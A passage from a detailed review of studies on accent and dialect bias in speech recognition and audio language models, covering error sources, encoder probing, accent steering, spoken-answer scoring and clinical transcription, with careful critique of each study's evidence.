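| The vowel of "bag" moves towards "beg" | bag | beg | White |

In their article, Wassink and colleagues attribute 20% of all errors to pronunciations of this kind. In the talk, the shares for 15 named dialect features add up to about 1% of the errors for white speakers, 7% for African American speakers, 15% for Yakama speakers and 18% for ChicanX speakers. Dialect features therefore made up a larger share of errors in the groups with more errors, but most errors in every group had some other label. For instance, the service wrote "topless" for the town of Toppenish and "lotta" for "lot of". Miscellaneous sound confusions made up between 16% and 36% of errors and may include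 dialect effects that nobody has catalogued.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, which Wassink co-wrote, used word lists from the same collection, in which speakers from the same four groups read single words in the frame "write ___ today". In 2022 the team sent the recordings to Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM. The average word error rate (WER) was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers. Koenecke and colleagues had asked for this same-region comparison. The gap between African American and white speakers was 5 points, compared with 16 in their study, but word lists contain no dialect grammar, and about four people per group are too few to settle the size of the gap.

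The paper concludes that two vowel patterns drive the extra errors for African American speakers: pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike, and pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently, which many people in the region no longer do. The services often wrote "cot" when an African American speaker said "caught".

The paper's own counts give this conclusion little support. Across the four services, it links 36 of the 6,305 errors on African American speech (0.6%) to the two vowel patterns or to simplified consonant endings, so fixing all 36 would hardly change the gap. The frame "write ___ today" gives a language model no help in choosing between "cot" and "caught", whereas an ordinary sentence usually would. The paper also argues that the acoustic model must be at fault because scoring sounds instead of words cuts the error rate by 42% to 54%. But that scoring gives partial credit for any near miss,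 whatever its cause. For example, transcribing "caught" as "cot" gets two of the three sounds right.

### Southern and Appalachian vowels

Vowels explain a larger share of the errors in a study of Appalachia, the mountain region of the eastern United States. In *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) recorded people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and another standard text. They processed the recordings with DARLA, a tool linguists use to transcribe speech and measure vowels. DARLA misrecognised more vowels for the Tennessee speakers than for the Pennsylvania speakers, and 50.2% of the errors on the Tennessee speech fitted the Southern Vowel Shift.

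The Southern Vowel Shift is a linked set of changes that move several vowels towards positions other vowels occupy in standard pronunciation. A related and better-known feature is the flattened "ay", the vowel in "I", "like", "diet" and "Sprite" in the title of Hampton's *I would like a diet Sprite* (2025). In the standard variety this vowel glides from "ah" towards "ee", but many Southern and Appalachian speakers hold the "ah". *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors* (Scott, 2023) gives "mall" for "mile" as an example of the errors that can result.

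The 50.2% figure is for vowels, not whole words, and an error that fits the shift may have another cause. DARLA is also much less accurate than a current commercial service. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022) reported that DARLA's WER was 59.5% for Southern speakers from the Appalachian region and 47.2% for speakers of the neighbouring Midland dialect. A system that makes better use of context might correctly recognise many of the words that DARLA got wrong. The study found no link between errors and speech rhythm, but speakers who kept their vowels further apart tended to have fewer errors, particularly in the Midland group.

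*Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties* reports a similar pattern within British accents. Among speakers of marginalised varieties, those who used more accent features got worse transcripts, and speaking slowly did not consistently help them. This is a correlation, like the link between dialect density and errors in the 2020 audit, but regional differences can't explain it because it compares people who speak the same variety.

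### Dropped consonants

Many English speakers simplify groups of consonants at the end of a word, as in "firs' place". Speakers of African American English (AAE) also do this, in regular patterns that depend on the neighbouring sounds. "Test" can become "tes'", and "cold" can sound like "coal". In the Pacific Northwest recordings, services transcribed "next" as "neck". However, Scott found that simplified endings were more strongly linked to errors for Yakama and white speakers than for African American speakers. A feature that linguists associate with AAE therefore doesn't necessarily explain why AAE speakers get worse transcripts.

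Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, estimated the effect more clearly by running wav2vec 2.0 on a much larger sample, 34 hours of interviews with 68 people in Washington, DC, from the CORAAL collection. Software labelled each relevant word as full or reduced, covering both simplified endings and "-in" for "-ing". Reduced pronunciation raised the error rate by 2 to 4 percentage points after adjusting for differences between speakers and between words, a small but statistically reliable effect. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because Mojarad and Tang did not check the software's labels against human judgement, and mislabelled words would make the two groups look more alike.

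Reduced words cause trouble partly because short words resemble many others. Mojarad and Tang count 21 words that differ from "tes'" by a single sound, including "guess" and "ten". A system without a language model has little to help it choose between them.

### When context helps and when it standardises

In a recogniser with a separate language model, the choice between two possible transcripts $W_1$ and $W_2$ of the audio $X$ depends on two ratios:

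$$\frac{P(W_1 \mid X)}{P(W_2 \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid W_1)}{P(X \mid W_2)} \times \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}$$

The first ratio on the right measures how much better the audio fits one transcript than the other. The second measures how much more likely one transcript's wording is than the other's, regardless of the audio. Suppose someone says "we passed the tes'" and the audio fits "Tess" three times as well as "test". If "test" is 100 times as likely as "Tess" in that sentence under the language model, context outweighs the audio, and the combined odds are about 33 to 1 in favor of "test".

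Now suppose an AAE speaker says "I be in my office by 7:30", meaning that they are usually there by then. The audio might fit "I be" four times as well as "I'll be". But a language model trained mostly on standard text might rate "I'll be" as 50 times as likely, so the system would favor "I'll be" by 12.5 to 1 and transcribe a habit as a plan. A language model trained on AAE might rate "I'll be" as only twice as likely, and the system would then correctly output "I be". (The ratios in both examples are invented.) Context therefore tends to help when a dialect changes how a word sounds but the language model still rates the sentence as likely, and to hurt when the dialect changes the sentence itself. Newer decoders also combine the audio with what their training text makes likely, though they don't calculate the two ratios separately.

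Mojarad and Tang measured the helpful effect of a language model by running wav2vec 2.0 on the same recordings with and without one. Without it, the system got 12,734 of the words they were studying wrong, and 1,006 of those errors (7.9%) were confusions with a word one sound away. With it, the system made 8,283 errors, of which 277 (3.3%) were such confusions. The language model therefore reduced similar-word confusions by 72% and total errors by 35%.

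The test was easy because the researchers had trained the language model on transcripts of CORAAL's Washington interviews, including those used in the test. The result shows how much context can help when the language model is trained on the dialect, but the gain would probably be smaller for new speakers or with a model trained on ordinary English text. Even here, the language model did not remove the penalty for simplified endings, which was 2.6 points without it and 3.1 with it.

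*Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* provides the best evidence of harm from context. Martin and Tang found 376 uses of habitual "be" and 2,974 other uses of "be" in CORAAL, and checked whether Google's service and Mozilla's DeepSpeech kept the right meaning. The word sounds the same in both uses, so pronunciation is unlikely to explain any difference. They tested each system first on the utterance alone and then on everything the speaker said before someone else spoke.

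| System and input | Ordinary "be" correct | Habitual "be" correct |
|---|---|---|
| Google, utterance alone | 71.6% | 32.7% |
| Google, whole turn | 76.9% | 28.5% |
| DeepSpeech, utterance alone | 39.2% | 8.0% |
| DeepSpeech, whole turn | 49.3% | 14.9% |

With extra context, Google did better on ordinary "be" but about four points worse on habitual "be". That drop is about 16 instances, so it could be partly chance, and DeepSpeech improved on both uses. The difference between the two uses is much too large to be chance, and it remained after Martin and Tang controlled for speech rate, noise, the individual speaker and errors in the surrounding words. The systems also made more errors on the words around habitual "be". On single utterances, Google's WER for the words before "be" was 55% when it was habitual and 37% when it was not.

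Habitual "be" can account for very little of the overall racial gap, because it came up only about once every 17 minutes in these interviews. That agrees with the 2020 audit's finding that grammar explains few of the errors. But when speakers use habitual "be", the system usually loses its meaning, which barely raises WER.

### What the encoder retains

With habitual "be", information is lost when the system chooses its words. Researchers can look for earlier losses with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers from one layer of the model while the model stays unchanged. If the probe can tell two pronunciations apart, that layer contains information about the difference, though the model may not use it.

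In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), Mojarad and Tang tested whether the encoder loses the consonants that AAE speakers drop. They probed all 12 encoder layers of small versions of both models, using 6,760 words from 156 speakers in Washington and Detroit. Half the words had full endings and half had reduced ones. The probes usually distinguished the two with 70–80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

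In a second, more revealing test, Mojarad and Tang trained a probe on the "n" that remains when a speaker drops the last consonant of a word ending in "nt" or "nd", then tested it on distinguishing full "nt" from full "nd" in other people's speech. It was about 93–96% accurate at the best layer. They conclude that the encoder keeps traces of the missing "t" or "d", so it treats a reduced ending as a variant of the full one.

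The probe may instead have learned to recognise whole words. The training and test sets had different speakers but could share words such as "went", and the probe did best in the later layers, where other research finds information about word identity. Either way, the encoder holds enough information to identify the right ending, at least for these two consonants. If a transcript still has the wrong word, that information may be lost after the encoder, but the study did not check which of these words the full systems transcribed correctly.

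In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where accuracy gaps begin. They studied seven models that learn first from untranscribed audio, as wav2vec 2.0 does, along with Whisper's encoder. At each layer, they trained a very simple decoder to transcribe voice commands. Non-native speakers and children already had higher error rates at the first layers. The gaps generally grew as accuracy improved and were near their widest at the layers that gave the best transcripts.

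Part of that growth occurs because the first layers get almost every word wrong for everyone, which leaves little room for groups to differ. But even these layers do slightly worse for the same speakers, which is harder to explain this way and suggests that some of the difficulty arises before a model has learned anything about words.

A model pretrained only on French showed the same pattern on non-native English as models whose pretraining included English, so a shortage of accented English in pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Non-native speech may vary more, which would make it harder for any model to learn. Fine-tuning the models for speech recognition made them more accurate but hardly changed the gaps.

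In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of error causes such gaps. An encoder represents each speech sound as a list of numbers, or a point in space. A system may fail for a group because that group's "e" sounds cluster in a different place from everyone else's, or because the cluster is in the right place but so spread out that it overlaps with the cluster for "i". Training on more speech from the group could teach the system where a displaced cluster lies, but it would help less with overlapping clusters because no boundary separates them well.

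The team looked for displaced clusters by training sound-recognising probes either on one group or on a balanced mixture, with the same number of speakers each time. Training on a group's own speech helped for some groups, sounds and layers, so some displacement exists. But the same groups almost always had the worst results, whichever speakers the probes were trained on. The team then measured how far each sound lay from the same speaker's nearest other examples of it. Speakers with more scattered sounds had lower accuracy in every group and model. The team concludes that scatter is probably the larger problem, though they did not change the scatter to test this. Microphones are an unlikely cause, because the recordings were clean and of similar quality across speakers. The results on ethnicity are less certain, because only 98 of the 951 speakers had an ethnicity label.

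### Removing accent information

*ACES* (Parekh, 2026) found that weakening accent information inside wav2vec 2.0 did not reduce errors on 700 Common Voice recordings in seven accents. At the model's third layer, 8 of the 768 directions were enough to identify the accent with 96.3% accuracy. Halving the signal along those directions raised the average WER from 32.7% to 33.0% and widened the gap between the best and worst accents from 21.3 to 21.7 points.

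Deletion didn't help, but changes that small on 700 recordings could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that it did harm. Parekh argues that deletion failed because the same directions separate accents and speech sounds. A second test supports this only weakly. Inaudible noise designed to disturb the accent directions widened the gap to 31.8 points, but noise aimed at random directions widened it to 30.9. Parekh also did not control for recording conditions, so the "accent" directions may partly reflect differences in speakers' microphones.

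In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got better results by shifting the accent information instead of deleting it. They worked with Qwen2-Audio, which feeds speech into a large language model. For each of eight accents, they calculated the average difference between accented and standard speech at every encoder layer, then added that difference as the model processed new recordings from other speakers. Shifts in the early layers did little, and shifts at the last layer caused severe errors. Shifts in the middle layers reduced errors for all eight accents. On the Scottish test recordings, WER fell from 26.7% to 6.8%.

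The mathematics suggests why the two methods might differ. Write $h$ for the numbers that represent a moment of speech, $d$ for the average accent difference, and $U$ for a matrix whose columns are the accent directions. Sun and colleagues compute

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

while Parekh computes

$$h' = h - \alpha UU^{\top}h.$$

Adding $d$ moves every sound by the same amount, so the distances between sounds stay the same at that layer. Parekh's method, with $\alpha = 0.5$, halves any difference between two sounds that lies along the accent directions. If "pin" and "pen" differ partly along those directions, the method makes them harder to separate. But the experiments also used different models, layers and recordings, so they don't establish that this is the reason.

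The Scottish improvement is also larger than users should expect. Sun and colleagues chose half of their 200 test recordings for each accent because the model had made mistakes on them, which raises the starting error rate. They tried the shift at 32 layers and four strengths on the same recordings, so the best setting may be partly fitted to those recordings. The gains were much smaller for Hindi, Arabic and Spanish accents. The standard speech for these accents came from a separate collection, so the shift may have included differences in recording as well as accent.

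Adversarial training, a third approach, penalises a model during fine-tuning if its final layers reveal who is speaking. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues found that it barely changed the accuracy gaps. In the phoneme study, it changed neither the scatter of the sounds nor the benefit of training a probe on a group's own speech.

### How well each cause is supported

The most common explanation for these errors is that models are trained on too little speech in the affected accents and dialects. For commercial services, researchers have only inferred this from the errors. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, states that standardised training data often miss AAE's changing sounds and vocabulary, but does not test this. Experiments on open models support the explanation directly. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on 197 pairs of Scottish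 and standard recordings, its WER on the Scottish test set fell from 26.7% to 9.3%, though some of that gain may come from learning the collection's recording style. The French-only model and the scattered speech sounds suggest that more data would not close every gap. Scott adds that even a training set that mirrored the US population would include only about 13% Black speakers, so their error rates would probably still be higher.

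The evidence that standardised training transcripts cause errors is indirect. The resemblance between Rev's transcribers and its recogniser is only a correlation. Whisper's invented speaker names show that a model can learn a behaviour from transcripts and that retraining can remove it, but they don't involve dialect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same AAE recordings, one with exact transcripts and one with standardised ones, and count how often each copy changed the speaker's grammar.

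The evidence that the decoder's preference for common word sequences reduces errors is stronger than the evidence that it causes them. Mojarad and Tang changed only the language model, and errors fell. When Martin and Tang changed the amount of context, one system recognized habitual "be" slightly less accurately and the other recognized it more accurately. Neither pair of researchers compared a language model trained on standard text with one trained on AAE, which would show how much overwriting comes from the training text. The preference also can't explain the whole racial gap, because wav2vec 2.0 had a clear gap on Fair-Speech without a language model.

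Recording conditions clearly affect accuracy, since adding noise to the same recordings raises error rates and can widen a gap between groups. The evidence that they explain the gaps in a particular dataset is usually only correlational, as with the cassette interviews from Princeville. Gaps remain in the Pacific Northwest word lists and in the voice commands that Herron and colleagues used, where recording quality was similar for all groups, so poor audio is not the only cause.

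## Experiments on AI models that score spoken answers

Audio language models are large language models that take speech as input and can answer, summarise or judge it. If such a model grades a recorded interview answer or a spoken exam, it receives the voice along with the words, and either can affect the grade. The model can therefore recognise every word a person says and still treat that person worse because of an accent, so a low word error rate (WER) doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

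Write the score as $f(W, V)$, where $W$ is the words and $V$ is the voice. To test for an accent effect, researchers hold $W$ fixed, change $V$ from accent $a$ to accent $b$, and average the difference over many scripts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(W, V_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(W, V_b)\right]$$

Any difference in scores beyond chance must come from something in the recordings other than the words. It might still come from speech recognition errors, so the researchers also have to check that the model recognised the words equally well in both voices.

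### The same script in five accents

*The Cost of Sounding Different*, a study by a University of Washington team, was published in October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The researchers gave four audio language models the same scripts in American, British, Chinese, Indian and Nigerian accents, and the models scored each recording from one to seven for delivery and for content. The voices were synthetic, and the team used 52 human speakers as a check.

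Some accents received lower scores than others despite accurate transcription, so misheard words can't explain the result. A lower delivery score might reflect a real difference in pace or clarity between two recordings, but such differences don't justify a lower content score when the script is the same.

The team linked the lower scores to acoustic distance, a measure of how different one voice sounds from another. This suggests that the models respond to the sound itself. They may have learned people's prejudices about particular accents, or they may rate any unfamiliar sound lower. Comparing accents that are equally distant from American English but differ in prestige would help distinguish between the two explanations.

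Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, give a mathematical reason why distance might matter. Some directions in an encoder's output separate one text from another, and other directions separate one voice from another. If the two sets of directions overlap, a scorer that uses the meaning also picks up some of the voice. For a simple linear scorer that uses only the meaning directions, the average squared difference in score between two groups of speakers is

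$$\bar{D}^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{m}\Lambda.$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the groups' average voices, $m$ is the number of directions in each set, and $\Lambda$ is the overlap, from 0 to 1. Doubling the distance between two accents doubles the typical difference in score, unless the overlap is zero.

Across ten encoders, the measured differences correlated with the overlap at 0.93, though the algebra makes a strong correlation likely. The formula doesn't predict which group gets the lower score, and it describes a linear scorer, which a full language model is not. But it shows how a model could score distant accents differently without identifying them.

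### Less helpful replies

Accent might also affect how well a model helps the speaker. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned 12 voices, one male and one female for each of six accents. Each voice asked the same 40 questions with and without hesitations, and three audio language models produced 2,880 replies. Gemini 3 Flash then scored the written replies, rather than the speakers, with no information about who had asked, so the scores measure the help that speakers received.

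When the AI judge rated replies one at a time, its helpfulness ratings did not differ reliably by accent (p = 0.33). But when it compared two replies to the same question, replies to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of their comparisons, the lowest share of any accent.

That figure exaggerates the disadvantage because it counts ties as failures to win. Each accent took part in 450 of the 1,350 comparisons, so the Eastern European replies won 142, lost 192 and tied 116. With the same number of ties and no bias, they would have won 167, or 37%. The difference between wins and losses was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but that result is for the worst-scoring of six accents. Multiplying the p-value by six to allow for this gives about 0.04, which is weak evidence.

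Human judges found a clearer difference. In each trial, eighteen people chose the most and least helpful of four replies. Based on a statistical model fitted to their choices, they would prefer a reply to an Eastern European speaker over a reply to an American speaker about 36% of the time. Replies to Indian speakers ranked first and replies to Southern British speakers ranked fourth, so the ranking doesn't simply follow social prestige.

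It is less certain that the models understood all the speakers equally well. The table gives each model's WER for two of the accents and the number of its 960 replies that the judge rated 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness.

| Model | WER, Eastern European | WER, Southern British | Low-rated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-Audio | 57.4% | 15.1% | 307 |
| OmniVinci | 5.8% | 9.1% | 568 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.8% | 8.4% | 4 |

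LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness was 0.59 points lower for its worst-served accent, Eastern European, than for its best-served, Southern British. Its word error rate was also far higher for the Eastern European voices, so poor recognition could explain some of that gap. That error rate is unreliable, however, because the model sometimes answered the question when asked to transcribe it. Qwen3-Omni recognised the Eastern European voices slightly better than the British ones, and its average helpfulness differed by only 0.14 points between its best-served and worst-served accents. OmniVinci provides better evidence that accent affects helpfulness beyond its effect on recognition, because its error rates were similar for all accents but its helpfulness still differed moderately.

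The small number of voices is a more basic problem. Eastern European women had the lowest average rating, 3.15, compared with 3.62 for Southern British women, but each group consists of one cloned voice. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't fully separate the effects of an accent from those of the individual speaker or flaws in the cloning.

### Open judgements from human recordings

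*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used many more voices, all human. In its main accent test, 406 people whose first languages were Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean or Russian read the same English paragraph. Twelve audio language models wrote a story for each speaker, suggested hobbies, reviewed the speaker as a job candidate, cast them in a show and profiled them as a luxury shopper. Another model extracted attributes from these texts, such as the candidate's competence or the shopper's budget.

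For each attribute, the researchers calculated how often each value $v$ occurred in each group $g$, written $P_g(v)$, and compared this with the average over all $G$ groups, $\bar{P}(v)$:

$$\text{nTVD} = \frac{100}{1 - 1/G} \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|P_g(v) - \bar{P}(v)\right|$$

A score of 0 means every group received the same mix of values, and the maximum is 100. If there were only two groups, and a model described 70% of Spanish speakers and 60% of Korean speakers as mid-level candidates and the rest as junior, the score would be 10.

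Accent made a statistically reliable difference in 19 of the 60 combinations of model and task. The average score was 12.3 for suggested hobbies but 2.3 for the job-candidate review, where only DeSTA showed a reliable difference. Part of each average is due to chance, because small groups never match exactly. In a second collection, where 24 people each read hundreds of sentences, the candidate review again had the lowest average score (2.0), although seven of the 12 models showed reliable differences.

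The low scores for candidate reviews are weak evidence that automated interviews are fair. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scored zero in the main test. Lin, Hirota and colleagues warn that a model can do this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and most models defaulted to middling competence and average pay. The "interview answer" was a standard reading passage, which gave the models little basis for any other judgment. The review also used broad categories, such as novice, solid contributor and expert, so a small penalty that would lower a score on a seven-point scale might leave a candidate in the same category.

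VIBE also has no American or British speakers for comparison, so it can show that a model treats Korean and Spanish accents differently, but not that the model penalises both. The score measures how much the groups differ and doesn't show which group does worse.

### Questions with fixed answers

Accent mattered much less when models answered multiple-choice questions. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduced BiasInEar, a benchmark of exam-style questions converted into synthetic speech. The English version has 400 questions in American, British and Indian accents. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 80.1% right in the American accent, 79.5% in the Indian and 79.4% in the British, averaged over male and female voices and two orders of the answer options. Reversing the order of the options lowered its accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, about three times the largest accent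 gap.

A model can be equally accurate across accents but get different questions wrong in each. To check for this, Wei and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when all answers match. Across accents and genders, it was roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Accent therefore changed some individual answers, but the effects on accuracy largely cancelled out.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the four models in the University of Washington study, so the contrast between the two studies is probably due more to their tasks than to their models. A multiple-choice question has a correct answer that depends only on the words, so once the model has understood them, the voice can change its answer only if it was already unsure. No rule determines whether an interview answer deserves a five or a six, so irrelevant cues can affect the score. The candidate reviews in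 VIBE suggest that asking for an open judgement is not enough to reveal an effect if the models default to a standard answer.

The choice of voices also affects the results. Synthetic speech lets researchers control the words closely, but the accents may be milder or more uniform than real ones. Shamsaie and Modarressi re-recorded any item on which a speech recogniser's word error rate exceeded 5%, which keeps the words clear but could remove the strongest accents. Human recordings include more natural variation, but the speakers may differ in microphone quality, confidence or reading skill as well as accent. Using both, as the University of Washington team did, is better than using either alone.

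Model choice probably explains part of the remaining disagreement. Eleven of the 12 models in VIBE have between two and eight billion parameters, and their scores varied widely, so one model's results don't reliably predict another's. DeSTA was the most accent-sensitive model in both collections, while the Qwen2.5-Omni models were among the least.

### Newer voice models

In September 2026 Shamsaie and Modarressi tested two newer voice models, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on comprehension questions about 120 short texts. They used 24 synthetic voices with American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin accents. The gap in accuracy between the accents each model handled best and worst was 5.7 points for GPT Realtime 2 and 4.8 points for Gemini. The models may have misheard some accents, so these gaps concern understanding more than judgement. All the voices came from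 one speech synthesiser, which may have imitated some accents less clearly than others.

*RedVox* (2026), a study of safety and fairness in speech models, reports statistically significant bias against non-native speakers of English in six of eight models. The effect was negligible for most models but medium for GPT Realtime 2, with an effect size of 0.35, where values below 0.1 count as negligible. The models did not score speakers in either study, so neither study shows whether newer models would repeat the University of Washington result.

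The newer models are also bad at naming accents. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had five synthetic voices with different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT Realtime 2 named each voice's accent correctly at most once in 15 attempts, usually choosing the country in the passage instead. Human listeners were right in 19 of 25 judgements.

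Accent may still affect the models' other answers. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested three models, which labelled 171 of 180 recordings as American whatever the accent, yet the quality of the models' replies still differed by accent. A developer therefore can't show that a model is fair by asking it to identify a speaker's accent.

Video adds another source of bias. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) paired the same recordings of native speakers with different faces. Most of the closed commercial models they tested reported a non-native accent when the face looked Asian. A model that assesses video interviews could therefore penalise applicants for an accent they don't have.

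### Judging from a transcript

An employer could withhold the speaker's voice from the judging model by giving it only a transcript. Wei and colleagues tested a version of this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n E4B, which first transcribed each spoken question and then answered it. Both models' answers became more consistent across accents. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure how much a transcript would reduce bias in open-ended scoring, where the voice can have more influence.

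A transcript removes the sound of an accent but keeps the recognition errors the accent causes. If a recogniser makes twice as many errors for one group, the judging model receives less coherent transcripts for that group and may score their answers lower. People appear to react similarly. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered ratings of both speakers and content. An employer could correct the transcripts by hand, but that would lose much of the saving from automation.

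A transcript's wording can also reveal a speaker's dialect. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of hiring evaluations, cites earlier findings that language models assign lower employability scores to speakers of African American English (AAE). Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a more recent study in which large language models associated different English dialects with stereotypes. An AAE speaker could therefore score lower with an exact transcript of "he a pastor" than with a standardised one. But standardising can change the meaning, as it does with habitual "be".

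Removing the voice also discards information that a judge may need. On *GlobeAudio* (2026), a benchmark of questions about audio in six languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% correctly from the recordings and 72.0% from Whisper's transcripts. The drop ranged from 8 to 15 percentage points depending on the language. Some of this drop must come from Whisper's errors rather than the missing voice.

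An employer who wants to assess only what applicants say can ignore tone and pronunciation, but a language test often has to grade them. *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs* (2025) compares ways of grading learners' spoken English. A language model working from text produced scores that correlated with human scores at 0.76, compared with 0.82 for an audio-based grader trained on similar answers. The text model wasn't trained on graded answers, so the small difference doesn't show how much hearing the voice improves grading.

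Adding notes about the voice to a transcript may not restore what the transcript leaves out. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) marked pauses in transcripts of role-plays by Asian learners of English, but this did not change how the language model DeepSeek-chat scored their fluency. The experiment included only 130 learners, so it could have missed a small effect. The speech recogniser's word timings were also less reliable for the least proficient speakers with the strongest accents, so pauses measured from those timings would be least accurate for those learners.

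## Evidence from clinics, hiring, language tests and everyday users

Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) warned that recognition errors could lead to biased hiring, grading and clinical records. Such harm occurs only if a system gets someone's words wrong, a person or another program relies on the transcript, and the speaker ends up worse off than with a correct one. Most research in clinics and workplaces measures only the errors. Evidence of harm comes mainly from users' accounts, and the most direct test of whether transcription errors bias interview scores found no meaningful effect.

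### Nurses' visits to patients at home

Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested speech recognition on conversations between nurses and patients of VNS Health, a nonprofit home-care provider in New York. They recruited 16 Black and 19 white patients, whose average age was about 68, but calculated error rates from only ten recordings, five from each group. They chose the longest conversations with plenty of patient speech and little background noise. Research assistants transcribed every word, including "um" and repetitions, because outside transcription services had a word error rate (WER) of 14%. The results cover only the patients' words.

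| System | Median WER, Black patients | Median WER, white patients | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe, general version | 50% | 33% | 17 | 0.016 |
| Amazon Transcribe, medical version | 54% | 37% | 17 | 0.0012 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 75% | 72% | 3 | 0.66 |

The p-values overstate the certainty of the Amazon gaps because the test apparently treats the 860 utterances as independent, although they came from ten people. One or two patients who mumbled or talked over the nurse could account for much of a 17-point gap. The larger audits found gaps in the same direction, but the size could easily be different in another ten patients.

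Short utterances were the clearest cause of errors in the study. Amazon's general service had an average WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, 51% on those of five to eleven words, and 37% on longer ones. Zolnoori and colleagues mainly blame diarisation, the step in which software labels who is speaking. When people talked quickly or at the same time, the software often recognised a patient's "okay" correctly but credited it to the nurse, and the scoring counted it as missing. Some of the measured error therefore comes from misidentifying the speaker rather than misrecognising the words. The nurse and patient wore microphones that recorded to separate channels, so a clinic might avoid many of these errors by transcribing each channel on its own.

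Average utterance length doesn't seem to explain the racial gap. The Black patients averaged 1,215 words in 95 utterances and the white patients 971 words in 77, or about 13 words per utterance for both groups. The Black patients could still have had more very short utterances, or more overlap with the nurse. Zolnoori and colleagues did not measure how accurately the software labelled speakers, so they can't rule out either possibility. They attribute the gap to a lack of diversity in the training data, but they did not count features of African American English (AAE) in the patients' speech or test whether those features led to errors.

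The results for particular kinds of words are mixed. According to the article's results section, both Amazon services made more errors on filler words for Black patients, but according to its discussion, they did better on Black patients' fillers. The most obvious place for a dangerous mistake is in the names of medicines and other medical terms, but the patients used only 21 of these, such as Tylenol and Xanax. The general service got 13 wrong and the medical version 10, and the error rates were higher for white patients.

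Zolnoori and colleagues also ran the transcripts through a program that counts words associated with emotions, risk and other themes. The transcripts from Amazon's general service contained too many words for emotion and risk, particularly for Black patients. The team is developing models that use recorded conversations to identify patients whose health may be getting worse, and a model that relied on these transcripts might misjudge Black patients more often.

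That harm is a prediction, because the study did not track diagnoses, treatment or health outcomes, and the services were not used in the patients' care. The error rates also don't account for how much current practice misses. Zolnoori and colleagues cite research finding that up to half of the risk factors discussed in these visits are never entered in the patient's record. Even a poor transcript might capture some of them, though probably fewer for the patients whose speech is transcribed least accurately.

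### AI tools that write medical notes

Newer clinical speech tools pass the transcript to a large language model, which writes a note about the visit for the doctor to check. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) reviewed 19 studies from 2022 to 2025 that combined speech recognition with language models in health care. The studies reported that the tools cut documentation time by 30% to 90%, but they rarely tested systematically whether the tools worked equally well for different groups. The review included only free-to-read, peer-reviewed studies, so it leaves out companies' internal tests and articles in subscription journals.

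In the home-care study, Whisper got most words wrong for both racial groups, which probably explains why the gap between them was small. Alabbad and Alhoshan read too much into that small gap when they suggest it shows that a model's design and training data affect how it handles dialect.

A language model could correct some recognition errors before they reach the note. Alabbad and Alhoshan describe an experiment by Adedeji and colleagues in which a language model's corrections to transcripts of accented English lowered the WER but did not consistently close the gap between regions. The WER of a transcript is a poor guide to the quality of the note, because a summary leaves out most of the words. If the recogniser misses "well" and "you know", for example, the note may be unaffected.

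The errors that do get through may be harder to spot. Suppose an AAE speaker says "my chest be hurting", meaning that it hurts regularly, and the recogniser writes "my chest is hurting". The note might then record pain today instead of a recurring symptom. Because the note would read fluently, the doctor would not see the signs of error that a garbled transcript would show. To measure this risk, researchers could have people with different accents and dialects describe the same symptoms, then count the wrong or missing facts in the finished notes.

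### Automated job interviews

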